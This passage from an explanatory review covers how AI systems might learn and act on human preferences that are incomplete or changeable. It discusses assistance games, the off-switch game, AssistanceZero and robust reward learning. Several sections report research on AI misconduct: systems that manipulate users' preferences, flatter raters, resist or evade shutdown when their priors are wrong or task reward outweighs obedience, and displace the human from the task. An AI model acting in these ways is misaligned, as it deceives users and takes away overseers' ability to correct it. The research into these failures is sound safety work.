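Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for human input. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, she is leading a one-year project to build simplified "toy" systems that do this. The project rejects what she calls the trichotomy assumption, that one option must be better than, worse than, or equal to another. In recruitment, for example, a system would ask the hiring committee to step in when two candidates are on a par, and the committee's view of what matters would also shape the algorithm's later decisions. Her team is also working on an app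 that takes users through the values at stake in a personal decision and asks which ones they might commit to.

Wang agrees that current AI leaves no room for hard choices but finds this proposal too sweeping. People have relied for decades on software that can't recognise a hard choice, and most of them don't mind. A self-driving car that handed every difficult trade-off back to the driver would be useless and dangerous. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose a holiday, though that would be a poor way to settle the student's question. Most of the open choices an assistant makes for Maya will be more like the holiday than the student's question.

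### What an optimiser cannot see

Wang's own argument is about how engineers build decision-making agents. One common method multiplies an option's score on each standard by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 55 per cent on cost, the improved Lisbon scores 6.7 and Barcelona 5.9, so the agent books Lisbon. The agent could compute the same scores if Maya clearly preferred Lisbon. An agent that gives every option a single score can represent one option as better than another or the two as equal, but it cannot represent a pair in which neither is better and they are not equal. Planning software for self-driving cars weighs safety against comfort and progress this way. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

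Another method lists all the undominated options. It would correctly list both the improved Lisbon and Barcelona, but it would also list the cake alongside preventing the Holocaust. It also can't distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or she may find them incomparable, and both bundles are undominated in either case. Checking whether the agent chooses each option half the time doesn't help, because it may also do that out of ignorance or because the options are tied.

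Wang's conclusion that agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices applies only to agents that rely on a single ranking, as a workaround he sketches shows. The agent would contain several reward models, each an ordinary optimiser with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option first, the agent has a preference, and if they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. With weights on cost of 40, 50 and 60 per cent, the first model ranks Barcelona first and the other two rank the improved Lisbon first, so the agent would identify Maya's choice as hard. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and the result depends on the range of weights. With a range of 45 to 55 per cent, the same agent would report a clear preference for Lisbon.

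Language models complicate the argument, because they readily produce explanations of why a choice is hard. Wang replies that a language model only predicts what someone facing the choice would write and doesn't weigh the user's objectives. Even if Wang is right, a correct warning would be useful to Maya however the model produced it. The experiments by Hosseini and colleagues are a better reason for doubt, because the models they tested usually chose a bundle even when the person's ranking left the choice open.

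Aligning machines with the norms of a role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, doesn't remove hard choices either. Wang objects that norms can produce them too, and his discussion of donated livers illustrates this. Suppose a machine's role is to allocate livers so as to save lives and treat every region fairly. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients in every region a better chance, but the longer transit increases the risk to recipients. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies using American records. They could eliminate policies that did worse on every measure, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Wang adds that experts could be certain and in complete agreement about which values matter, and still agree that no exact exchange rate between them is correct.

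### How forced comparisons hide the problem

A machine that learns from people's choices may never detect that a choice was hard. Suppose Maya books a trip to Lisbon rather than another city. Wang lists three explanations, all of which fit the same booking. Maya may have preferred Lisbon all along, she may have found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or she may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking about it.

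Developers often make matters worse by requiring people to choose between two answers from a language model. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what such data look like if the person judges by two standards and has no fixed way to trade them off. They assume that each time she has to choose, she settles on a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that she chooses *x* over *y* is then approximately

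Φ( [t × D₁ + (1 − t) × D₂] / [τ × |D₁ − D₂|] )

D₁ and D₂ are how much better *x* does than *y* on the first and second standards, and are negative where *x* does worse. Her average weight on the first standard is *t*, and τ measures how much that weight varies. Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns the result into a probability.

Suppose Maya's weight on cost averages 50 per cent and typically varies by 10 percentage points. If someone makes her choose many times between each pair of holidays, her answers will look like this:

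| Comparison | How often she chooses the first |
|---|---|
| Improved Lisbon or original Lisbon | 100% |
| Original Lisbon or Barcelona | 50% |
| Improved Lisbon or Barcelona | 80% |

A machine that assumes noisy rationality will infer from the last row that Maya mildly prefers Lisbon and chooses wrongly one time in five, but she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forcing a rational person to compare incomparable options makes her look less rational than she is.

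The table also shows that repeated comparisons can provide evidence that Maya's standards conflict. If she had a single ranking and made random errors with a constant spread, the second row would mean that she valued the original Lisbon and Barcelona equally. She would then choose the improved Lisbon equally often over either of them, but she doesn't. The formula explains the difference because her answers vary more when the standards conflict. A machine that sees each comparison only once lacks this evidence.

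One remedy is to let people decline to choose. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a person with two utility functions could select both options when neither option scored better on both functions. From 100 such choices, a program recovered the two functions, except for differences that would not affect any choice. But the simulated person always knew when two options were incomparable. Real people may decline to choose because they can't tell two nearly identical options apart, which Benavoli and colleagues distinguish from a real conflict between standards. Wang doubts that most people could reliably say which of the two applied to them. An answer of "I can't compare these" could therefore have several causes, but it would still record information that a forced choice discards.

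### Whether the deliberation is only unfinished

Some philosophers and decision theorists deny that anyone's preferences are incomplete in this way. According to *epistemicism*, there is always an exact fact about how two options compare, and a person who finds the choice hard doesn't know it. If Maya's true weight on cost were 45 per cent, Barcelona would be better for her than the original Lisbon and worse than the improved one. Her hesitation would show only that she hadn't worked this out. Some economists similarly classify missing comparisons as "bounded rationality", which suggests a lack of time, information or ability. On either view, the action gap is an evidence gap after all, and a machine could close it by inferring Maya's preferences more accurately than she can.

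Wang replies that Sartre's student would still have found his choice hard if he had known exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. The reply shows that the difficulty isn't only a lack of facts about the consequences. But the student might still not have known how much each consequence mattered to him, so the reply doesn't refute epistemicism. Wang describes epistemicism as a minority position and doesn't argue against it further.

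The dispute is about what happens when someone does reach a decision. Chang and Wang both think that deliberation can give a person a preference she didn't have before, even if she learns no new facts. Suppose Maya thinks carefully about her holiday and comes to prefer Barcelona. If careful thought would always have led her to Barcelona, we could say that she preferred it from the start, and a machine could have booked it for her. But if she could just as easily have reasoned her way to Lisbon, she had no earlier preference for the machine to discover.

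Nobody can make Maya deliberate twice from the same starting point, so any evidence about whether she could reach different answers is indirect. The order effects that Armstrong describes suggest that thinking about an unfamiliar question can lead to more than one answer. It is less clear that this applies to a choice like the student's, which a person may think about for months. But even if all deliberation has a single correct end, an assistant often has to act before Maya reaches it. The assistant can't settle the choice by adjusting the weights it gives her preferences until one city ranks first, unless it knows that she would have adjusted them in the same way.

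### Alice and Bob

A complete ranking can also leave the action open if the person isn't sure the ranking is right. Suppose Alice and Bob each have to choose one of three options, and there are two utility functions for judging the options.

| Option | Score under U₁ | Score under U₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| z | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Alice believes that one of these functions describes her values, but she doesn't know which and gives them even odds. Bob is certain that he cares about both equally. Both choose *z*, which has the highest average. They would also agree about any other set of options, as long as Alice learned nothing new about her values, because her probabilities and his weights produce the same averages.

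Now suppose the machine discovers that the function U₁ describes Alice. Her best option is *x*, which is worth 10 to her, while *z* is worth only 7. Bob's best option is still *z*. If the machine treats Alice like Bob and gives her *z*, its regret is 3. If it treats Bob like Alice and gives him *x*, its regret is 1.5. Neither of them has behaved irrationally, so this problem would remain even if the machine could separate people's preferences from their mistakes.

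One reply is that Alice would look for information. If she could find out which function was hers before choosing, she would be certain of an option worth 10, compared with an expected 6.5 from choosing *z* now. She should therefore be willing to give up to 3.5 to find out, while Bob should give up nothing. If Alice reads moral philosophy or asks older friends what they regret, a machine can tell her apart from Bob. This reply works when she has some way of finding out. If she has none, for example because nobody yet knows the answer, she has no reason to look, and her behaviour matches Bob's again. This is a problem even if it is true of only one thing she cares about.

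Another reply is that a capable enough machine could learn from Alice's wider behaviour by studying her as a physical system. Even the way she eats breakfast reveals something about how her brain works, and with enough clues the machine might predict how she would respond to a moral argument she has never heard. It could also present the argument and see what she does. There is no reason to think this is impossible, and it would show that she isn't like Bob. But it wouldn't fully determine what the machine should do for her. If an argument moves Alice from *z* to *x*, it may have helped her discover what she already valued or changed what she values. And if the machine becomes convinced that U₁ is hers while she still asks for *z*, it has to choose between her judgement and its own.

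### Two ways to satisfy a preference

If an argument can change what Alice wants, then changing her preferences is another way to satisfy them. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, defines a preference as satisfied if what the person prefers is so, even if she doesn't know it or feel pleased. We can therefore satisfy someone who has a banana but would prefer an apple by giving her an apple or by making her prefer the banana. An assistant that knows Maya dislikes getting wet could likewise warn her about the rain or persuade her to enjoy it. If its only goal is for her to have satisfied preferences, it has no reason to favour the warning.

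Changing someone's preference isn't always wrong. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so the kindest thing her parents can do may be to interest her in painting, sport or punk music. Later she gets engaged to a man who wants a honeymoon by the sea, while she wants one in the mountains. They can't afford both and refuse to go separately, so anyone who wants to satisfy them both has to change at least one person's mind.

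Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that one should use what Zinke calls a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates a strong desire for whatever is already the case. If the Amazon contains an even number of fish, the machine makes the user strongly want that number to be even. A natural objection is that people also prefer not to have their preferences tampered with. Zinke answers that the machine can remove that preference first, unless it protects itself as well as all the others. Even then, enough satisfied desires like the one about fish could outweigh its violation.

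Most people would want a rule to satisfy existing preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. This rule allows the parents to encourage painting and forbids the machine. Zinke argues that the aim of satisfying preferences can't justify the rule, because that aim counts old and new preferences equally. The justification has to come from another value, such as autonomy. Zinke's target is preference utilitarianism, but the argument applies equally to an AI system whose only instruction is to see that people's preferences are satisfied. However well the system knows those preferences, its designers still have to tell it when to satisfy them as they are and when to change them.

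### Whose preferences count when the action changes them

Designers could tell a machine to judge every outcome by a person's current preferences. Persuading Maya to enjoy the rain would then achieve nothing, because she currently wants to stay dry. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this rule and seven others, and finds problems with all of them.

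As in *Constructive Alignment*, the machine's actions in their model can change the person's preferences as well as the world. The total reward over a period is then

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the machine's action and *R* is the reward for moving from one state to the next. The symbol θ stands for the state of mind from which the person judges that move, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The designers have to decide whether θ is her state of mind at the start, at the end, at each moment or under some other conditions.

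In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He now rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and believers rate each further one at 100. If each step counts by his preferences at the time, the running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. By his original preferences, the system should never show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while by his new ones it always should, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*.

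The numbers alone don't justify trusting the original preferences here, although most readers will. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe a change that seems desirable. For example, the −100 could come from a pupil who hates music lessons, and the 100 from the same pupil after she has learned to love them. A machine that has only the reward functions and the effects of its actions can't distinguish the pupil's case from the believer's.

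Relying on the original preferences can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but an assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate each further step of that life at −10. According to his original preferences, the assistant should still keep encouraging him forever.

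The table lists the eight rules:

| What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The preferences she has at each moment | Rewards the machine for making her easier to please |
| The preferences she ends up with | Gives the machine even more freedom to change her |
| The preferences she starts with | Can lock them in, or make her later self miserable |
| The preferences she would have had without the machine | Can't credit the machine with helping her improve on them, and may still reward influence |
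| The preferences she has at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often allows the machine to do almost nothing |
| Only the next step | Makes the machine less capable, and some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One set of preferences that the designers regard as correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change her |
| All the preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate the result as worse than inaction | Often allows the machine to do nothing at all |

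Existing systems follow some of these rules, though their designers may not have intended this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human feedback is closer to the second, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model trained this way can earn better ratings by flattering or misleading them.

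Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, mostly on small examples built to expose their weaknesses, so their results don't show that every possible rule must fail. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes are changing without any theory of whose preferences count. Friends rely on shared judgements about which influences are acceptable. A parent who encourages music lessons and a recruiter for a conspiracy theory may both leave someone glad of their influence, but we approve only of the parent. A machine would need those judgements as well as an accurate record of what the person wants before and after being influenced.

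### Options the person has never considered

People's preferences may also not cover new situations. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that no brain could hold enough information to rank all the situations a powerful machine might bring about. People can't even represent the present state of the planet in detail, so their preferences about it are bound to be coarse, and a full ranking would have to cover a far greater number of possible futures. He compares us considering alien states of consciousness to our ancestors ten million years ago considering space colonisation.

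The argument from storage space proves less than Vinding wants. A person doesn't need to store a separate preference for every possible future, because a few basic values can rank options she has never imagined, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example shows.

Vinding's other argument is more persuasive. Small amounts of new information or experience can reverse a person's view of a moral question. He says this happened to him when he heard some arguments about utilitarianism that were new to him. Suppose a machine has a complete description of Maya's brain today and has to predict which dish she would choose for dinner in twenty years, from a menu of ingredients that nobody has invented yet. Her choice will depend partly on where she lives, whom she eats with and what she has tasted by then. None of that is in her brain today, so the machine can't find the answer there, however good its scanner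 is. At best, it could predict her choice under each possible history, and those choices may differ.

The assistant can wait and ask Maya about a dinner, but this is harder with some new options. Suppose a clinic offers a treatment that would permanently remove her need for sleep, and she has to decide this year, before anyone has lived with it for long. Her existing preferences rule out the treatment if it would leave her in constant pain. But if it would give her more time with her friends and end her dreams, which she has never had reason to value or disvalue, her preferences may not rank it above or below staying as she is.

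## How value-learning schemes choose when preferences leave options open

A machine may end up with several utility functions for the same person. They may be competing guesses about what she wants, or standards she holds at the same time with no fixed way of weighing them. In both cases, the machine needs a rule for using these functions to choose one action.

### Averages, worst cases and regrets

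Suppose Maya's employer offers her a choice of three benefits, and her assistant has to claim one today while she is out of reach. The assistant can't tell from her record whether she cycles for pleasure or to save money. The table shows the value of each benefit to her under each explanation, followed by the figures that three common rules use.

| Benefit | If she cycles for pleasure | If she cycles to save money | Average at even odds | Worst value | Worst regret |
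|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling holiday | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Cash bonus | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Bicycle repair vouchers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A machine that maximises the average value picks either the holiday or the cash, which are tied. If it maximises the worst value instead, it picks the vouchers, the only benefit that can't turn out to be worthless. If it minimises the worst regret, it also picks the vouchers, because they are never more than 6 worse than the best benefit available. If the vouchers were worth more than 5 under both explanations, the machine would pick them under all three rules. At any value between 0 and 5, it would pick them under every rule except averaging.

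The two cautious rules can also pick different options. Suppose option A is worth 10 under the first explanation and 3 under the second, while option B is worth 4 under both. Maximising the worst value picks B, since A could be worth only 3. Minimising regret picks A, because it is at most 1 worse than the best choice, while B could be 6 worse.

Tossing a coin between the holiday and the cash has an expected value of 5 under either explanation. By that measure, it beats the vouchers on all three rules. But half the time, Maya would get something worthless. A designer who wanted to prevent that would have to score the result after the toss, not before.

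More evidence about Maya can change the odds. If the assistant becomes 70 per cent sure that she cycles for pleasure, the averages are 7, 3 and 4, and the averaging rule selects the holiday. The cautious rules don't depend on the odds, so they still select the vouchers until the assistant can rule one explanation out. Maya's journeys are evidence of what she values, but they can't settle which rule the designers should use, because that depends on how much risk of misreading her the assistant should take. The assistant could ask her how careful to be, but if her answer fits more than one interpretation, it needs a rule for that too. All three rules also compare numbers across utility functions, so rescaling one function can change the choice, as it did with the red and blue lamps.

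### What asking is worth

If the assistant could phone Maya, it would do better to ask her why she cycles, because she would then get a benefit worth 10 under either explanation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why standard models leave this out. In those models, a machine can replace its candidate reward functions with their average without changing its behavior, but this holds only if it can't learn more about the reward. When a person can answer a question or press a switch, a machine that averages too early loses the benefit of what it would have learned from them.

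An *assistance game* includes that value in the machine's objective. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. What the reward depends on, written θ, is known at first only to the human. The two players' joint score is

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here *s* is the situation, *h* is the human's action, *a* is the assistant's action and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over everything uncertain, including θ. The assistant can base its actions only on what has happened so far, so it has a reason to watch the human and ask questions. It also has less reason to mislead her than a system trained on her ratings, because its score depends on θ and not on her approval.

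The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose Maya's assistant can accept a flat on her behalf. It assigns probability 0.6 to the flat being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10.

- Accepting the flat is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
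- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking Maya is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always answers correctly.

Asking gains 4 over the next best move, which is the expected loss that she would prevent. In general, if *U* is the value of the action, the gain from deferring to a faultless person is the smaller of two amounts:

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

Deferring improves on switching off by the expected benefit of the action in the cases where it is good, here 6, and on acting by the expected harm in the cases where it is bad, here 4. Neither amount can be negative, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the machine thinks both cases are possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value for a rational decision-maker.

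People also make mistakes. If Maya gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, she turns down some good flats and accepts some bad ones, so asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of asking falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4, which equals the value of accepting the flat without asking. With equal stakes on both sides, a machine that would otherwise act should ask as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If her answers were random, *e* would be 0.5 and asking would be worth only 1.

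*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also allows for a person who isn't always rational. Benavoli and colleagues object that it unrealistically treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. Under noisy rationality, people make fewer errors when the stakes are higher. With β = 1, Maya would misjudge a flat worth 10 or −10 about once in 22,000 times, but she would misjudge a lampshade worth 1 or −1 about 27 per cent of the time. An assistant that was 80 per cent sure that each had positive value should therefore ask her about the flat but buy the lampshade without asking.

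This relation between a person's mistakes and a machine's willingness to ask may not hold with more than one machine. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled two machines under one human supervisor. In some cases where the machines were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them preferred supervision more as the supervisor became less rational.

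### Confidence and wrong priors

Critics worry that a machine will stop deferring as it becomes more confident. The flat example shows how quickly the gain shrinks:

| Machine's confidence that the flat is good | Value of accepting it | Value of asking a faultless person | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
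| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

At 99 per cent confidence, asking gains only 0.1, so a small delay or annoyance outweighs it. Benavoli and colleagues added a penalty for each message to their version of the game. A machine with no uncertainty then never deferred, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise anyone who wants to keep supervising a machine not to penalise it for sending messages.

One reply is that a machine *should* defer less as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the child doesn't. And if a machine is right to be 99 per cent confident, Maya loses only 0.1 on average when it doesn't ask. The reply is good only when the machine's confidence is justified.

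Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the confidence may not be justified. The paper gives examples in which programmers' errors in the set of reward functions a machine considers remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) Suppose Maya's assistant considers two explanations of her behaviour, under which the flat is worth 10 or 2. The flat is actually worth −10 because it would take her away from her sister, which neither explanation accounts for. Both explanations imply that she would be better off in the flat, so when Maya says no, the assistant can only treat her answer as a mistake and has no reason to stop.

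This is the more serious objection, because the machine fails to defer in the cases where someone most needs to correct it. The formal guarantees don't cover those cases. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that the human and the robot share common knowledge of the prior, and acknowledges that this is unlikely in real applications. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee a form of obedience to shutdown requests in an assistance game. They require, among other things, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the human has observed.

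Differences in what the human and the assistant observe can cause problems even without a programming error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch can be useful even on a machine that knows a person's utility function exactly, because the person may know a crucial fact about the world that the machine doesn't. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that, when the two have different information, giving the human more of it or the assistant less can make the assistant less inclined to wait for the human's decision. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differing beliefs undermine the guarantees of both the original game and their own.

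Designers could respond by having a machine track its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only its single best estimate, it never deferred. Even rough approximations of the full range of possible utility functions did better. The simulations are a good argument against relying on a single estimate, but the researchers drew the utility functions from the type of distribution that their models assume, so they didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

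Carey suggests relying on less. A system might follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if its prior is wrong. Nayebi's proposal goes in this direction by giving deference a value of its own. The agent has five separate utility functions, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the human's decision;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
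4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

The weights are far enough apart that no possible task reward can outweigh waiting. In the single-decision game, the agent waits no matter how confident it is about the task, so mistaken beliefs about what Maya wants can't remove its reason to ask her.

Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown instructions absolute priority over other goals, and they explain why a fixed bonus for obedience might not be enough. If obeying earned a bonus of 100 and each task was worth 10, a machine would gain by evading shutdown when that let it complete eleven more tasks. Nayebi avoids this problem by limiting the value of the task.

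A fixed priority gives up the flexibility of the original game. Under Nayebi's first utility function, the car would wait for the toddler. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be fully open to correction and still leave people worse off. To rule this out, he assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the human always switches the agent off when letting it act would be worse in expectation. The scheme is a promising way to make sure that Maya is asked, but she still has to decide the answer herself.

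### AssistanceZero

Researchers had mostly studied assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the computer game *Minecraft*. A human and an assistant build a house together on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The goal is to match a plan of the house that only the human can see. Adding or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the structure closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes it further away.

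Under this scoring, a block that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so placing it gains points immediately only if *p* is above one half. Early in the game, few particular blocks are that likely to be right. When the assistant was trained with a standard learning algorithm, most of its early attempts lost points, and it learned to build almost nothing. Even with adjustments, it contributed only about 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then stop the human from building so that it could do the building itself.

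AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next actions from what has happened so far. The assistant searches through possible sequences of moves, using those predictions to estimate how each would turn out. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the chess program Petersen used as an example. AlphaZero could search this way because the rules of chess and the conditions for winning were programmed in.

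Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two other kinds of assistant. One predicted what a human would do next and did that when it was confident, much as autocomplete does. The other had extra training to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives average results with a simulated human partner, on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
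|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the player broke one.

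This is strong evidence that a machine can act usefully before it knows exactly what a person wants. It can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the rest of the house, and leave the decorations until it knows more. The results also depended on a realistic model of the human. Models that assumed nearly optimal play, including one based on noisy rationality, predicted real players' actions poorly and built much faster than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation, and trained it on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

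The experiment is weaker evidence about Maya's harder choices. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations about what people might want were roughly right. The plan also specified every block, so the player always had an answer. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply the method to language models by treating messages as actions, drawing θ from a large set of written task descriptions, and having a second model judge whether the assistant completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but Laidlaw and colleagues have not yet built it.

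### Planning for the worst reward function

An assistance game needs a probability for each thing the person might want. Lazzati and Metelli do without these probabilities. They assume only that the true reward function is somewhere in the feasible set. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing *x* when *r* is the true reward function, their rule is to

choose the *x* that makes the largest L(r, x), over every *r* in the feasible set, as small as possible

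What the loss measures depends on the use. When the machine is choosing a policy, the loss is regret, so this is the rule of minimising the worst regret, by which the assistant chose the vouchers for Maya. The calculation shows that if the assistant has to pick one of the three benefits outright, the lowest limit it can guarantee on its regret is 6. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that use. If it is too high, the designers can collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

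Rob-ReL, the algorithm they built on this idea, doesn't choose actions. It estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It accepts three kinds of evidence: demonstrations known to be within a stated distance of the best possible, comparisons of two courses of events, and comparisons of two policies. It treats the comparisons as free of error. It then works as follows:

1. Find the reward function in the feasible set that favours the first policy most, and call the difference in value *M*.
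2. Find the one that favours the first policy least, or favours the second policy most, and call the difference *m*.
3. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the estimate.
4. Report half the distance between them, (M − m)/2, as the largest possible error.

The algorithm estimates some of these quantities from samples, so its guarantee allows for a small extra error. With high probability, the estimate's worst-case error exceeds the lowest the evidence allows by no more than that amount. The data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The guarantee assumes that at least one reward function satisfies every piece of evidence with some margin.

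In the researchers' example, Alice travels along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, isn't given these values and has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, the feasible set still allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports an estimate of 0.2 and a largest possible error of 0.82. Its actual error is 0.19. A method that used an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

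The range includes negative numbers, so six pieces of evidence are not enough to tell which policy Alice prefers. Steering right could leave her worse off by up to 0.62, and steering left by up to 1.02. If a machine had to choose one and minimised the worst regret, it would therefore steer right, which happens to be correct.

The robust approach is attractive when nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities, and it takes into account every reward function that the evidence leaves open. But one strange reward function that the designers fail to exclude can greatly influence the machine's choice. If the feasible set contained every reward function and its opposite, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply, and the machine could guarantee no better than half the largest possible regret. The designers therefore need normative assumptions to make the set small enough to be useful.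 If their model of the person is wrong, the true reward function may lie outside the set, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Keeping the standards separate

The rules so far combine several scores into one. Benavoli and colleagues propose keeping the scores separate when a person has several standards and no fixed way of weighing them. Each option has a *vector* of payoffs, a list with one score for each standard, and the machine looks for undominated options.

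They use two definitions of an undominated option, which can give different results. Suppose Maya cares about both pleasure and money, and the first two columns of the benefits table are her scores by those standards. Under one definition, an option is undominated unless another option scores higher on at least one standard and no lower on any. All three benefits are undominated in this sense. Under the other definition, an option must score highest on at least one standard. This includes the holiday and the cash but excludes the vouchers, which both cautious rules chose. Someone has to decide whether a compromise that is best by neither standard should remain available.

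In one version of the assistance game, the machine compares a new option with the status quo. It can make the change, do nothing, or let the person decide. If she decides, she accepts the new option if she finds it better and otherwise keeps what she has.

Suppose Maya has already booked the original Lisbon trip. If the assistant suggests alternatives, she will switch to the improved Lisbon trip, which is better for both cost and architecture, but not to Barcelona, which is better only for architecture. The assistant can't lead her to a worse holiday through a series of swaps, since each swap has to be an improvement.

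Benavoli and colleagues prove that returning the choice to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the machine is uncertain about her preferences. They describe this as essentially the same result as in the ordinary off-switch game, but it is weaker in one respect. In the ordinary game, an uncertain machine always does best by deferring to a rational person. Here, switching Maya to Barcelona without asking wouldn't be dominated either, because neither trip beats the other by both standards. She keeps Lisbon because of a separate rule in the scheme, under which the machine takes no action when the options are incomparable.

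The machine also has to choose which option to suggest. Benavoli and colleagues describe three strategies for the simpler case of a person with one utility function. A "natural" machine suggests the option with the largest expected improvement, a "corporate" one suggests the option the person is most likely to accept, and a "collaborative" one looks for a large improvement that the person is also likely to recognise. Suppose one flat has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 better than Maya's present home, and another has a 50 per cent chance of being 10 better. If she loses nothing by turning down a bad flat, the expected improvement is 0.9 for the first and 5 for the second, so the natural machine suggests the second and the corporate machine suggests the first. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the corporate strategy leads to many messages, and that companies often charge for language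 models by use.

The drawback of returning choices to people is that they have to make them. Benavoli and colleagues expect a machine that has to learn several utility functions to be more uncertain and therefore to defer more often. Wang's warning about a car that hands every difficult trade-off back to its driver applies here too. But the scheme suits incomplete preferences better than one that adds up the scores, because it doesn't need an exchange rate that Maya has never settled.

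### When the person has no answer either

Asking works well if Maya knows the answer and the assistant doesn't. The schemes differ more when she has no preference to report:

| Scheme | What it does when Maya has no preference |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Picks the highest average, as if the weights were hers |
| Worst value or worst regret | Picks a cautious option, whether or not she wants caution |
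| Off-switch game | Asks her, and treats her answer as evidence of a value that the action already has for her |
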